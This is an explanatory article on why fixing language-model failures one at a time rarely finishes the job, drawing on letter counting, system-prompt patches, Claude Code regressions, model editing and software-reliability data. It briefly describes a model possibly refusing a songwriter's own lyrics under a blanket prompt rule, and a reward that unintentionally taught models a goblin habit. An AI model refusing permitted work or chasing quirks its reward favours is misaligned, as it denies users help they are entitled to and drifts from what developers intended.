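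Both outlets suspect, without direct evidence, that OpenAI hard-coded the answer, which would make it a fixed answer as the table defines it. OpenAI could also have added training examples about "strawberry," or the model could have picked up the answer from the many web pages that discuss the question. Any of these would produce the right answer for "strawberry" and leave "cranberry" wrong. Rabe and colleagues had already noted in January that many models had improved on the famous question, but that recent ones still got small variants wrong.

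The same announcement covered the car wash question. 9to5Google got the right answer, but GPT-5.5 still advised TechRadar's writer to walk. If OpenAI had stored a fixed answer to that question, the product evidently didn't apply it every time.

An earlier improvement had similar limits. Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* reports that GPT-4o had started to get "strawberry" right but still had trouble counting the Es in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. This is a harder test than "cranberry" because the text is much longer.

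### Repairs that cover more words

Anthropic first used a general instruction. In the system prompt for Claude 3.7, it told the model to count letters step by step, "assigning a number to each," before answering (*Claude's System Prompt*, 2025). This should work for "cranberry" as well as "strawberry," because writing the letters out one at a time usually makes each a separate token. The model can then count the Rs without having memorized how many "berry" contains.

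Claude 4's system prompt no longer included the instruction, but the model still answered the strawberry question correctly. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) concludes that Anthropic had almost certainly moved the behavior into post-training. That is plausible, but the blog post mentions testing only "strawberry", the most famous example, and the model could have memorized the answer.

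A more thorough repair changes how the model receives text. Before a model processes a token, it looks up a long list of numbers for it, called an embedding. Rabe and colleagues mixed the token's spelling into this list:

e = ½(e_token + e_spelling).

Here e_token is the ordinary embedding, and e_spelling combines the embeddings of up to 16 bytes in the token, each adjusted for its position. In English, a byte is usually one character, so from the start the list of numbers for "berry" contains some information about each letter.

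In each pair of small models trained on the same text, one had the change and the other did not. In the largest pair, the change raised the share of correct letter counts from 12.6% to 27.4%, and the share of correct answers to questions such as "What is the third letter?" from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither model could spell a word backwards. The models with the change also predicted text slightly better in general, by about as much as 8% more computing would have achieved, and most of their benchmark scores were higher.

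The repaired model still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong, though it was tiny by current standards. A developer also has to make this change before training starts, so it can't fix a model already in use.

### Where letter counting stands now

In the October 2026 tests by Larni and colleagues, larger open models had nearly solved the simpler tasks. Given four worked examples, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 gave the right length for 95.8% of strings, compared with 88.0% for the 9-billion version and 69.8% for the 2-billion version. Several models were almost always right about whether a word contained a given letter.

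Other character tasks remain hard. When asked for the characters between two numbered positions in a text of several hundred words, the best model was right 6.75% of the time. Letting a model think before it answers doesn't reliably help either. Qwen3.6-27B recognized palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time with thinking off and 88.6% with it on.

These tests didn't cover the leading commercial models or the exact task of counting one letter. In June 2026 Yank-Jacobs found that Google's AI Overview still reported Ps in the word "Google" and that ChatGPT still had trouble with the Ns in the days of the week. Newer models may well do better. A model that can run code can also count letters exactly with a one-line program, if it runs one.

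### Lines in the system prompt

Developers address many small complaints with system prompt lines because these are quick to add and easy to remove. When Anthropic dropped the letter-counting line from Claude's prompt, it added one against opening a reply by praising the question. Willison (2026) compares the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. The newer prompt includes an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely," "honestly" and "straightforward," which many users had complained about.

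A line added to a prompt to patch one failure doesn't help a company that builds on the same model with its own prompt. The line can also lose its effect when it is combined with other instructions, as Jo's template for the car wash question did inside a longer prompt.

A line added to a product's prompt to fix one complaint accompanies every request, including many that have nothing to do with that complaint. Fable 5.1's prompt forbids reproducing song lyrics even if the user pastes in the lines and says they are from the user's own song. This closes an obvious loophole, but it could also lead the model to refuse someone who did write the song. The same prompt includes an example in which a parent wants a blue hedgehog on a birthday banner and the model offers a skateboarding axolotl to avoid drawing Sonic. Willison sent the parent's request word for word and got the same axolotl, but this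 doesn't show whether axolotls now turn up in response to other requests.

### The Claude Code quality drop

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that the model had become worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, each meant to improve the product.

The first change was meant to reduce delay. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium, which in its tests made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. On April 7 the company restored the higher default, which presumably brought back some of the delay.

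The second change, on March 26, was meant to make resuming an old session faster and cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug made it keep deleting older reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug probably also made customers reach their usage limits sooner, because the software could no longer reuse stored text.

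The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

The third change was a patch for Claude Opus 4.7's tendency to write too much. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool uses to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, the length limits lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

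The instruction caused trouble partly because the wordiness makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, according to Anthropic. It also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though it was not added for them. Anthropic now wants its staff to limit such changes to the model they are meant for.

A drop of this size is also hard to detect. Suppose a model completes 70% of the tasks in a test, and a developer runs 500 tasks with the old prompt and another 500 with the new one. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.9 percentage points, so a real three-point drop would be hard to distinguish from chance. The developer would need to run about 1,900 tasks with each prompt for the drop to equal two standard errors.

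The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish this from the usual variation in feedback. The company now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to this system prompt, and to use a more gradual release for any change that might reduce the model's ability.

The rollbacks worked, and Anthropic considered all three problems solved by April 20. Rolling back was fairly easy because the model itself had not changed. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, it had to replace the whole model and lost whatever the update had improved.

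### Goblins

A change to the reward can affect much more than the developer intends. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how its models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal habits. It found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, but did not consider this especially alarming.

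The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and whose system prompt asked for playful language. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it had almost 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the models with a reward for the Nerdy style. When it compared the reward's scores for different answers to the same task, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than those without in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward favored a playful style that often included creatures, so it unintentionally rewarded mentioning them.

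OpenAI applied this reward only in the Nerdy setting, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The same network writes the answers in every setting, so a habit that training strengthens in one setting can appear in others. OpenAI also describes a loop that strengthens the habit. Developers reuse some of the model's answers, which now contain more goblins, as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training makes goblins more common still. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins, and the investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

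OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4. The company also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered users the Nerdy personality, but even without it, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its programming agent.

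Retiring the personality removed the habit where it was most visible but left it in the next model. The changes to the reward and the data address the cause and should work better, but OpenAI published its account before there was evidence from a model trained entirely without the faulty reward. Filtering by word could also remove harmless text. OpenAI seems to have considered this, since it noted that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

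### Teaching a model one fact at a time

New training examples can over-correct a model. Tülu 3, for example, learned from questions about false inventors to deny real ones, and adding questions about real inventors reduced the problem. Researchers have also tried model editing, a narrower method that changes a small part of a model so that it gives a new answer to one question.

Many editing methods pick out one table of the model's numbers, W, that strongly affects the answer. Let k be the model's internal representation of the subject as it enters that table, and m the output that would lead to the new answer. The method looks for a change Δ that makes

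‖(W + Δ)k − m‖

as small as possible, while keeping the table's output for a sample of other subjects nearly the same.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine such methods on two small open models. One edit makes the model say that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. They then asked the edited models to complete a sentence saying what her mother tongue is *not*. A model that had learned the new fact would name a language other than English.

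A Llama model edited with MEMIT, a widely used method, gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary questions in one dataset and to 69.4% of the negated ones. The edit had mostly linked the subject to the new answer, regardless of what the sentence said about them. After MEMIT edits, Qwen gave the new answer 93.4% of the time, but when asked whether the new fact was true or false, it answered "true" only 37.3% of the time.

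Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine editing methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong. On one dataset, the edited Llama models gave the new answer to negated questions only 4% to 8% of the time. Small models also handle negation poorly in general, so editing may not have caused every error. But the other three datasets show clear over-correction, which earlier tests missed because they included no questions where the new answer would be wrong.

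Some edits fail even on the original question. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered incorrectly. The edited model was right 38.5% of the time on average, while standard tests of the same methods report about 96%. The standard tests were easier. If the answer was two words long, the model was given the correct first word before it had to produce the second, and it was stopped after two words, so it couldn't go on to contradict itself.

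When an edit did work, it usually survived rewording. Across three models, the success rate was 38.9% with the original wording and 35.1% with a paraphrase. Single edits also did little harm to unrelated answers. But after 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, the average success rate was only about 10%.

Making many edits can also damage a model's other abilities. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) reports that two leading methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, made models substantially worse at mathematics, judging the sentiment of a text and drawing inferences when they changed thousands of facts at once. The paper's own method kept nearly all of these abilities through 10,000 edits. *FisherEdit* (2026) describes a method that penalizes changes to parameters important to the model's other work, and it did less damage than three competing methods. The edited model's perplexity, a measure of how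 poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000, and its scores on six other kinds of task stayed stable.

Both results suggest that these newer methods can avoid damaging general ability, but they come from the methods' inventors. Preserving old abilities also doesn't guarantee that a model uses the new fact sensibly. Most everyday failures are habits, such as recommending a walk whenever the distance is short, and editing one fact would not remove them.

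### When a new version loses old answers

Developers usually make more than one change between versions of a model, and a version that is clearly better overall can still have many regressions. An early report of a regression drew much attention in 2023. Researchers had shown GPT-4 a set of 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%.

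The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor suggested that GPT-4 may never have been good at recognizing primes, and that the update may only have changed its default answer. Every number on the test was prime, so a model that always says "yes" scores 100% and one that always says "no" scores zero. Mixing in numbers that aren't prime would have tested this explanation, just as the gift-card version of the car wash question tests whether a model simply answers "drive" by default. A user who relied on the March version would still have seen its answers reverse.

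In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured regressions more systematically in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they counted the questions that the old version got right and the new version got wrong. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test.

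| Update | GSM8K accuracy, change in points | GSM8K right answers lost | MMLU-Pro accuracy, change in points | MMLU-Pro right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +3.1 | 2.6% | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +4.8 | 8.1% | −0.6 | 29.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +12.7 | 23.6% | +1.8 | 28.3% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +9.2 | 4.2% | +8.2 | 27.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +35.6 | 4.9% | +14.2 | 24.7% |

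In the Llama update, 85 of 1,047 right answers on GSM8K became wrong, while roughly 150 wrong ones became right. The average score shows only the net gain of about 65. Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 named the howler monkey.

Some of these losses reflect chance rather than a lost ability. If two versions each had a 90% chance of getting any question right, independently of each other, the second would get 10% of the first's right answers wrong even though neither version was worse. Guessing makes this effect larger on MMLU-Pro, where the old models got well under half of the questions right, some surely by luck. The low rates on GSM8K are more informative because the better models rarely have to guess there. The models are small and ran without thinking, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current ones.

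Sheng and Lu also tried a partial rollback. They used signs such as low confidence to pick the 10% of requests on which the new version seemed most likely to have regressed, and sent those to the old version. In the three cases they examined, picking requests based on differences between the two versions recovered between 27% and 31% of the lost answers. But the old version also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right, and accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three cases, by 1.8 points.

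### Removing one shortcut and exposing another

In 2023 Li and co-authors found that training an image model to ignore one misleading cue could make it depend more on another. They called this the Whac-a-Mole effect. In UrbanCars, one of their benchmarks, cars usually appear against a matching background and next to a matching object, so a model can rely on either cue instead of the car itself.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a mathematical explanation for a simplified model. Each cue has a strength s, which depends on how well it predicted the answer in training. The model is right when its margin is above zero:

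M = s(car) + strengths of helpful cues − strengths of misleading cues.

Suppose the car itself has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 1.5. In a photo with a misleading background and a helpful object, the margin is 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the model is right. If a developer then trains the model to ignore objects, the margin becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the model gets the same photo wrong. The background's strength hasn't changed, but the model seems to depend on it more because the object no longer happens to offset it.

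The repair still helped in the worst case, a photo in which both cues are misleading, where the margin rose from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing another cue never makes the worst case less accurate, although particular groups of photos can get worse. The order of removal also matters. If the developer had removed the background first, the worst margin would have been 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and every photo would have been classified correctly with one cue still in place.

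In simulations, accuracy changed in the direction this theory predicts in 99.4% of cases, and image-recognition networks showed the same pattern. The theory assumes that every training example teaches the model to ignore the cue. When Alavi changed only half of the examples, just 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the model still used the cue to some extent.

Mistakes in the new training examples can do more harm than leaving a cue in place. Developers increasingly use one program to edit examples, such as by swapping the background, and another to check that the right answer is still the same. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, Alavi included one bad edit among 1,000 examples. Once the model fit that example, its accuracy on the hardest group fell to zero. Limiting how closely the model could fit its training data made it less vulnerable to such errors.

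## Whether fixing failures one at a time can finish the job

Some patches backfire, but others work, and a large developer could make thousands. How much that would help depends on how the failures are divided between common and rare ones.

### A million kinds of failure

Suppose a model has a million kinds of everyday failure, and the developer repairs them in order, starting with the most common. Each repair removes one kind and changes nothing else. If the kind at rank r occurs at a rate proportional to 1/r, the first n repairs remove this share of all failures:

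(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000).

If the rates fall faster, in proportion to 1/r², each fraction in the formula becomes its square.

| Repairs | Failures removed if rates fall as 1/r | Failures removed if rates fall as 1/r² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20% | 94% |
| 100 | 36% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 99.94% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | more than 99.99% |

If the r-th most common failure occurs at a rate proportional to 1/r, each tenfold increase in repairs removes only another 16% of the original failures. Removing 90% of them takes about 237,000 repairs, compared with six if the rate is proportional to 1/r².

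*A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) instead assumes that each fault's failure rate is a fixed fraction of the one before. The first 100 repairs remove 99.4% of failures if that fraction is 95%, but only about 1% if it is 99.99%.

All these figures depend on the assumption that the developer knows the ranking. In practice, a failure may get attention because it is funny. Few people need to know how many Rs "strawberry" has, so fixing that answer probably did little to lower ChatGPT's overall failure rate.

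### Repairs that add failures, and repairs that remove many

Suppose each repair has a 1% chance of creating a new failure as common as the 100th kind. In the 1/r case, the 10,000th kind is 100 times rarer than the 100th, so repairing it adds as many failures as it removes, on average. Further repairs make the model slightly worse, even though about 32% of the original failures remain.

Retesting after every repair helps, because a new failure as common as the 100th most common one is fairly easy to find. The developer then has to repair the new failures too. If each repair creates b new failures on average, clearing a million failures takes 1,000,000/(1 − b) repairs. That is about 1.18 million if b is 0.15 and two million if b is 0.5. If b is 1 or more, the developer never finishes.

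*Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) reports that the UK nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one, even if the change was a repair, so engineers must demonstrate its reliability from scratch. To show with 99% confidence that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers would need about 4,600 test runs without a failure after the last change.

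A repair can also remove many failures at once. If the million kinds fall into 1,000 classes of 1,000, and each repair removes a whole class, then 1,000 repairs remove all the failures instead of 52%. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this approach for ordinary software. For example, memory protection stops one program from overwriting another's data, whatever bugs either program contains. Giving an agent a clock similarly helps with every task that depends on the time. Adding questions about real inventors to Tülu 3's training data also reduced a whole class of failures, by making the model less likely to deny true inventions in general.

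### IBM's software faults

The classic measurements come from Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software. Adams examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each failure to its origin. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) summarizes the data. The table groups the faults by the average time before a typical user would encounter a particular one.

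| Average wait for one user | Share of faults | Share of the failures users meet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

Repairing the most common 1.4% of the faults would remove 53.7% of failures, while repairing the rarest 61.6% would remove only 2.9%. The rarest 61.6% cause about 6.6% of failures in the 1/r model and almost none in the 1/r² model, so the tail of the IBM data lies between the two. But the table can't include faults that no user had yet encountered, so the real tail was probably longer.

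Cobb and Mills conclude that developers should test software on random samples of real use, which tend to reveal the common faults first. They calculate that such tests lengthen the time between failures 21 times as effectively as tests designed to cover every path through the program. They were promoting a development method built on this kind of testing, but the calculation follows directly from Adams's figures.

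They also write that, in most of the cases Adams traced, an attempt to fix one failure had introduced the cause of another. *Zero Defect Software* gives a lower figure for informally developed code, where 15% or more of fixes lead to deeper failures. If each repair had a 15% chance of adding a fault, only about 15% of all faults would come from repairs. Those faults could cause most failures only if they were triggered much more often in use than the original faults.

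The number of failures fixed is a poor guide to how many remain. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) describe two releases of a large commercial system in which almost all the faults testers found before release were in parts of the program that then had almost no failures in use. One explanation is that testers examined those parts thoroughly and neglected others. Similarly, a language model may have a long list of patched failures because it is bad or because its developer searched hard for failures.

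### How fast the failure rate can fall

Developers usually repair a fault after it has caused a failure, so use does the ranking for them. Suppose a fault causes failures at rate λ and someone repairs it as soon as it appears. After t requests, the fault is still there with probability e^(−λt), so it adds λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate. This is largest when λ = 1/t. Common faults have probably gone by then, and rarer ones add little. The largest possible contribution is 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, so N faults together add at most

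N/(et).

*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) credits this bound to Bishop and Bloomfield. With a million faults, the failure rate after a billion requests could still be as high as 0.037%. If 1.2 billion users each send one request a week, that is about 440,000 failures a week. If a fault has to cause 100 failures on average before the developer corrects it, the bound rises to 3.7%.

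Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, argue that large programs usually come close to this kind of worst case. Their failure rates fall roughly as 1/t, which fits Adams's measurements. A developer therefore needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to reach an average of 10,000 hours between failures. They also describe a common experience in which a testing team improves a program quickly at first and then more slowly, but important bugs soon turn up again when another tester takes over.

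A failure rate that falls as 1/t approaches zero with enough use, and a popular chatbot accumulates requests very quickly. Ten times as much use can mean a tenth as many failures per request. But the bound assumes that people keep using the program in the same way and that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged. Neither assumption is safe for a language model, because users bring new kinds of requests as models improve, and a change to the training can affect every answer.

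### Self-driving cars

Driverless cars are a closer comparison, because they also rely on trained models and meet situations nobody listed in advance. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail of surprises could keep a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing from working. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* explains that each surprise is unlikely and probably absent from the training data, but there are a huge number of them.

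One reason for such a tail is that ordinary features combine. Twenty yes-or-no features of a road, such as rain or a missing sign, give more than a million combinations. *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* argues that when each rare problem is different in kind, patching one won't fix the others, so repeated fixing never brings the failure rate close to zero. The argument is convincing if a developer has to handle every combination separately. But if the car's software has learned what a closed lane is, it may handle closures in rain even if it has never encountered one.

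In June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because their software could not recognize some construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Cars in San Francisco and Phoenix had driven into closed areas, sometimes past signs announcing the closure (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It was the company's fourth safety recall in 28 months (WFTV, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue*, 2026).

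In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, this time because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) writes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The June repair may have failed, or it may have covered only some closures. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, also notes cases in which a software fix did not solve the problem.

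These recalls are good evidence that a class of failure can persist after a repair, but they don't show that Waymo's cars are getting worse. A growing fleet encounters more closed lanes even if each car handles them better. Waymo also kept its service running on surface streets during the June recall, so a product can be useful long before anyone has dealt with all its rare failures.

### What the tail looks like in language models

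No published study seems to have ranked a deployed language model's everyday failures by rate. The closest measurements are of success on difficult tasks. For a single problem, the chance that k independent attempts all fail shrinks exponentially with k. Across a set of problems, though, researchers have found that the average failure rate shrinks much more slowly, as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains this by a small share of problems with extremely low success rates. Repeated attempts soon solve the easier problems, and the hardest few then account for most of the remaining failures.

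The mathematics is much the same as in the IBM case, with attempts in place of tests. The data come from mathematics problems, formal proofs and attempts to make models misbehave, and they predate current models. They suggest that heavy tails occur in language models, but they don't show the shape of the distribution for requests about car washes or clinic appointments.

Training data also have a tail. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) estimates the share of a text made up of words that appear in it only once, assuming that word frequencies fall as 1/r^α, where r is a word's frequency rank. For large samples of m words from a big enough vocabulary, this share shrinks roughly as m^(1/α − 1). Ten times as much data cuts it by a factor of about 2.2 when α = 1.5 and 1.6 when α = 1.25, but hardly reduces it when α = 1. If ideas and situations follow the same pattern, a larger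 training set will always contain new things that the model sees only once. That is a problem mainly if the model needs to see a situation several times before it can handle it, which depends largely on how well it applies what it has learned elsewhere.

### Sutskever's two students

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence. In the interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said he found it confusing that models do so well on hard tests and still make basic mistakes.

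His example is a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes and fixes it but introduces a second bug. When the programmer points that out, the model apologizes again and brings back the first, and the two bugs can keep alternating. In the repair formula, b is 1 in this case, so the work never ends.

Sutskever suggests that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded. His more detailed explanation is that developers have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, whereas for pre-training they use all the text they can get. He hears that every company has teams producing new tasks. These teams want the model to look good at launch, so they may take ideas from the tests, perhaps without meaning to. If the model then fails to apply what it has learned to other tasks, its scores will rise faster than its usefulness.

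To explain why, Sutskever compares two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agrees that the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every past competition problem and then generate more.

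When Patel asks what the second student has, Sutskever says only that they have "it." He argues that evolution can't be the whole explanation. People might learn to drive in ten hours because their ancestors needed good vision and movement, but no ancestor needed to write code, so people probably have a better general way of learning. Sutskever says he has ideas about what that way of learning is but can't discuss them publicly, so outsiders can't assess them.

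His account of how companies choose tasks is also hearsay, though it is plausible. A developer that trains on tasks resembling a test can fix the failures the test measures while leaving many others. At least part of the claim that models generalize much worse than people is easier to check, because researchers can train a model on one task and measure how its performance on other tasks changes.

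### More tasks, or better transfer

Patel draws two possible remedies from Sutskever's account. If skill at coding competitions doesn't bring good judgment about software, developers could add a wider range of training tasks, such as building many kinds of good applications. Or they could look for a training method that lets a model that learns one kind of task improve at others. In the ranked model, adding tasks means making more repairs, while better transfer means each repair removes a larger class of failures.

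Experiments show that gains from reinforcement learning can transfer to other settings, but not dependably. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in one simulated setting at a time and tested it in others. The settings were a shopping site, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Training on the shopping site raised success there from 34.4% to 58.0% but lowered success at household tasks from 25.8% to 10.8%. Training on Sokoban lowered success on the shopping site from 34.4% to 15.0%.

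In another set of runs, the model first saw worked examples from three of the four settings. All 12 scores in settings not used for reinforcement learning still fell, though often by less.

Training on Sokoban preserved other abilities better than training on the household simulation did, so realism did not explain which training did least harm. The researchers think it helps if a task contains a lot of information and needs long plans. To test the effect of more information, they added irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall, to the training tasks. This raised average success in the other settings in all six comparisons, presumably because the model had to pick out what mattered. But only one of the 15 individual scores ended up above its level before reinforcement learning.

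The effect of training also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every task.

Cheng and colleagues explain this through strategies. On 240 questions, the base version of Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question over 16 attempts, and the trained version used 2.66. Training seems to change which strategies a model prefers, and the preference carries over to problems that look similar. In their simplified theory, the probability of strategy z on a new problem x′ is

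π_new(z|x′) ∝ π_old(z|x′) · ∏ᵢ [π_new(z|xᵢ)/π_old(z|xᵢ)]^cᵢ,

where the product runs over the training problems xᵢ, and cᵢ measures how much each resembles the new one.

Suppose a model is equally likely to use exact algebra or try out cases. Training on one problem raises the probability that it chooses algebra to 90%, which multiplies the odds by nine. On a new problem with c = 0.5, the odds triple, so the model chooses algebra 75% of the time. Its success rate on the new problem rises from 50% to 75% if only algebra works there, but falls to 25% if only trying out cases works. The same training can thus fix one failure and cause another, and we can't tell which will happen from how closely the problems resemble each other.

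That is a problem for anyone hoping that enough training on mathematics and code will remove everyday failures as a by-product. Under the theory, variety might help, because a model that trains on many kinds of problem has to keep more strategies in use. *GlyphBench* (2026) supports this. Training one model on 100 games with different rules improved its results on 31 reasoning tasks outside the games, and the gains were larger than from applying the same method to 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. Those sets are very small, so the comparison is weak evidence about the huge collections that leading developers use.

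Training on one kind of data can substantially improve a model's performance on others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer will respond to an agent's actions. Reinforcement learning on text commands alone raised its score on those commands from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 for search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 for calls to other tools. These gains appeared within ten training steps. The researchers attribute them to general knowledge of how computers respond to actions. Gains this fast may also come partly from learning what the task requires, because this version of the model had not previously been trained to make these predictions.

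### Failures that disappeared without a patch

If general training makes every kind of failure ten times rarer in a new model, 90% of failures disappear, whatever the shape of the tail. In the 1/r case, achieving the same improvement by patching would take 237,000 separate repairs.

Something like this has happened with several everyday failures. Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro both got the car wash question right every time in Wunderlich's test. Both models came out before the question spread online, so their developers can't have patched it. DeepSeek V4 Pro also roughly matched the human raters on CORE-100. Separate patches seem unlikely to have achieved that, although developers may have trained on similar questions.

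GPT-4's sensitivity to small changes in the Alice problem also seems to have largely disappeared by o4-mini, and nobody could have patched thousands of rewordings one by one. Models that write out their reasoning can detect a mistake before giving an answer, which helps with many kinds of failure at once.

Ordinary repairs have a good record too. Patel points out that aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and that bugs in Linux, a widely used operating system, are harder to find. He thinks this is mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) gives figures for several kinds of fault in the core of Linux. Between versions 2.6.0 and 3.0, the code grew by 160% and the number of faults per line fell by 57%, which implies about 12% more faults in total. Programmers added faults at a growing rate, but in many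 versions they removed even more. The count for one kind of fault fell to 8 and then rose to 19 within a few versions.

Linux therefore became more reliable for its size but never ran out of faults. For many purposes that is enough. A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* notes that the big technology companies build complex software by releasing it with bugs and fixing them as they come up. Another replies that this software is still full of bugs and doesn't need to be highly reliable. Both are right, and how reliable a language model needs to be also depends on its use. A long tail of failures is much less of a problem in a chatbot that suggests recipes than in an agent that pays invoices.

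Automation may also reduce the work of patching. Programs can already search for odd behavior, as WeirdChat shows, and they can write training examples to correct it. A developer might eventually be able to make hundreds of thousands of repairs, provided they rarely cause new failures.

But general training doesn't make every failure rarer. In Sheng and Lu's comparisons, new versions of small models got some questions wrong that the old versions had got right, and GPT-5.4, a strong model, still often missed constraints like the one in the car wash question. The evidence supports relying mainly on general improvement to reduce everyday failures and patching those that remain common or serious, but it doesn't suggest that either approach will remove them all.

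### Learning on the job

Another possibility is to let models learn while people use them. Sutskever thinks the field has put too much weight on finishing a model before release. People start jobs without most of the knowledge they need and learn it by working. He imagines releasing something like a very bright 15-year-old, eager to learn to be a programmer or a doctor, whose deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel adds that copies of a model could learn different jobs and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do.

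Learning from each user's corrections would help with a long tail of failures, because a failure that is rare overall can be common for one user. For example, a clinic might close its booking desk every Wednesday afternoon while its agent keeps offering appointments then. A developer with a billion users would probably never hear about it, but an agent that learned from the clinic's first correction would stop making the mistake.

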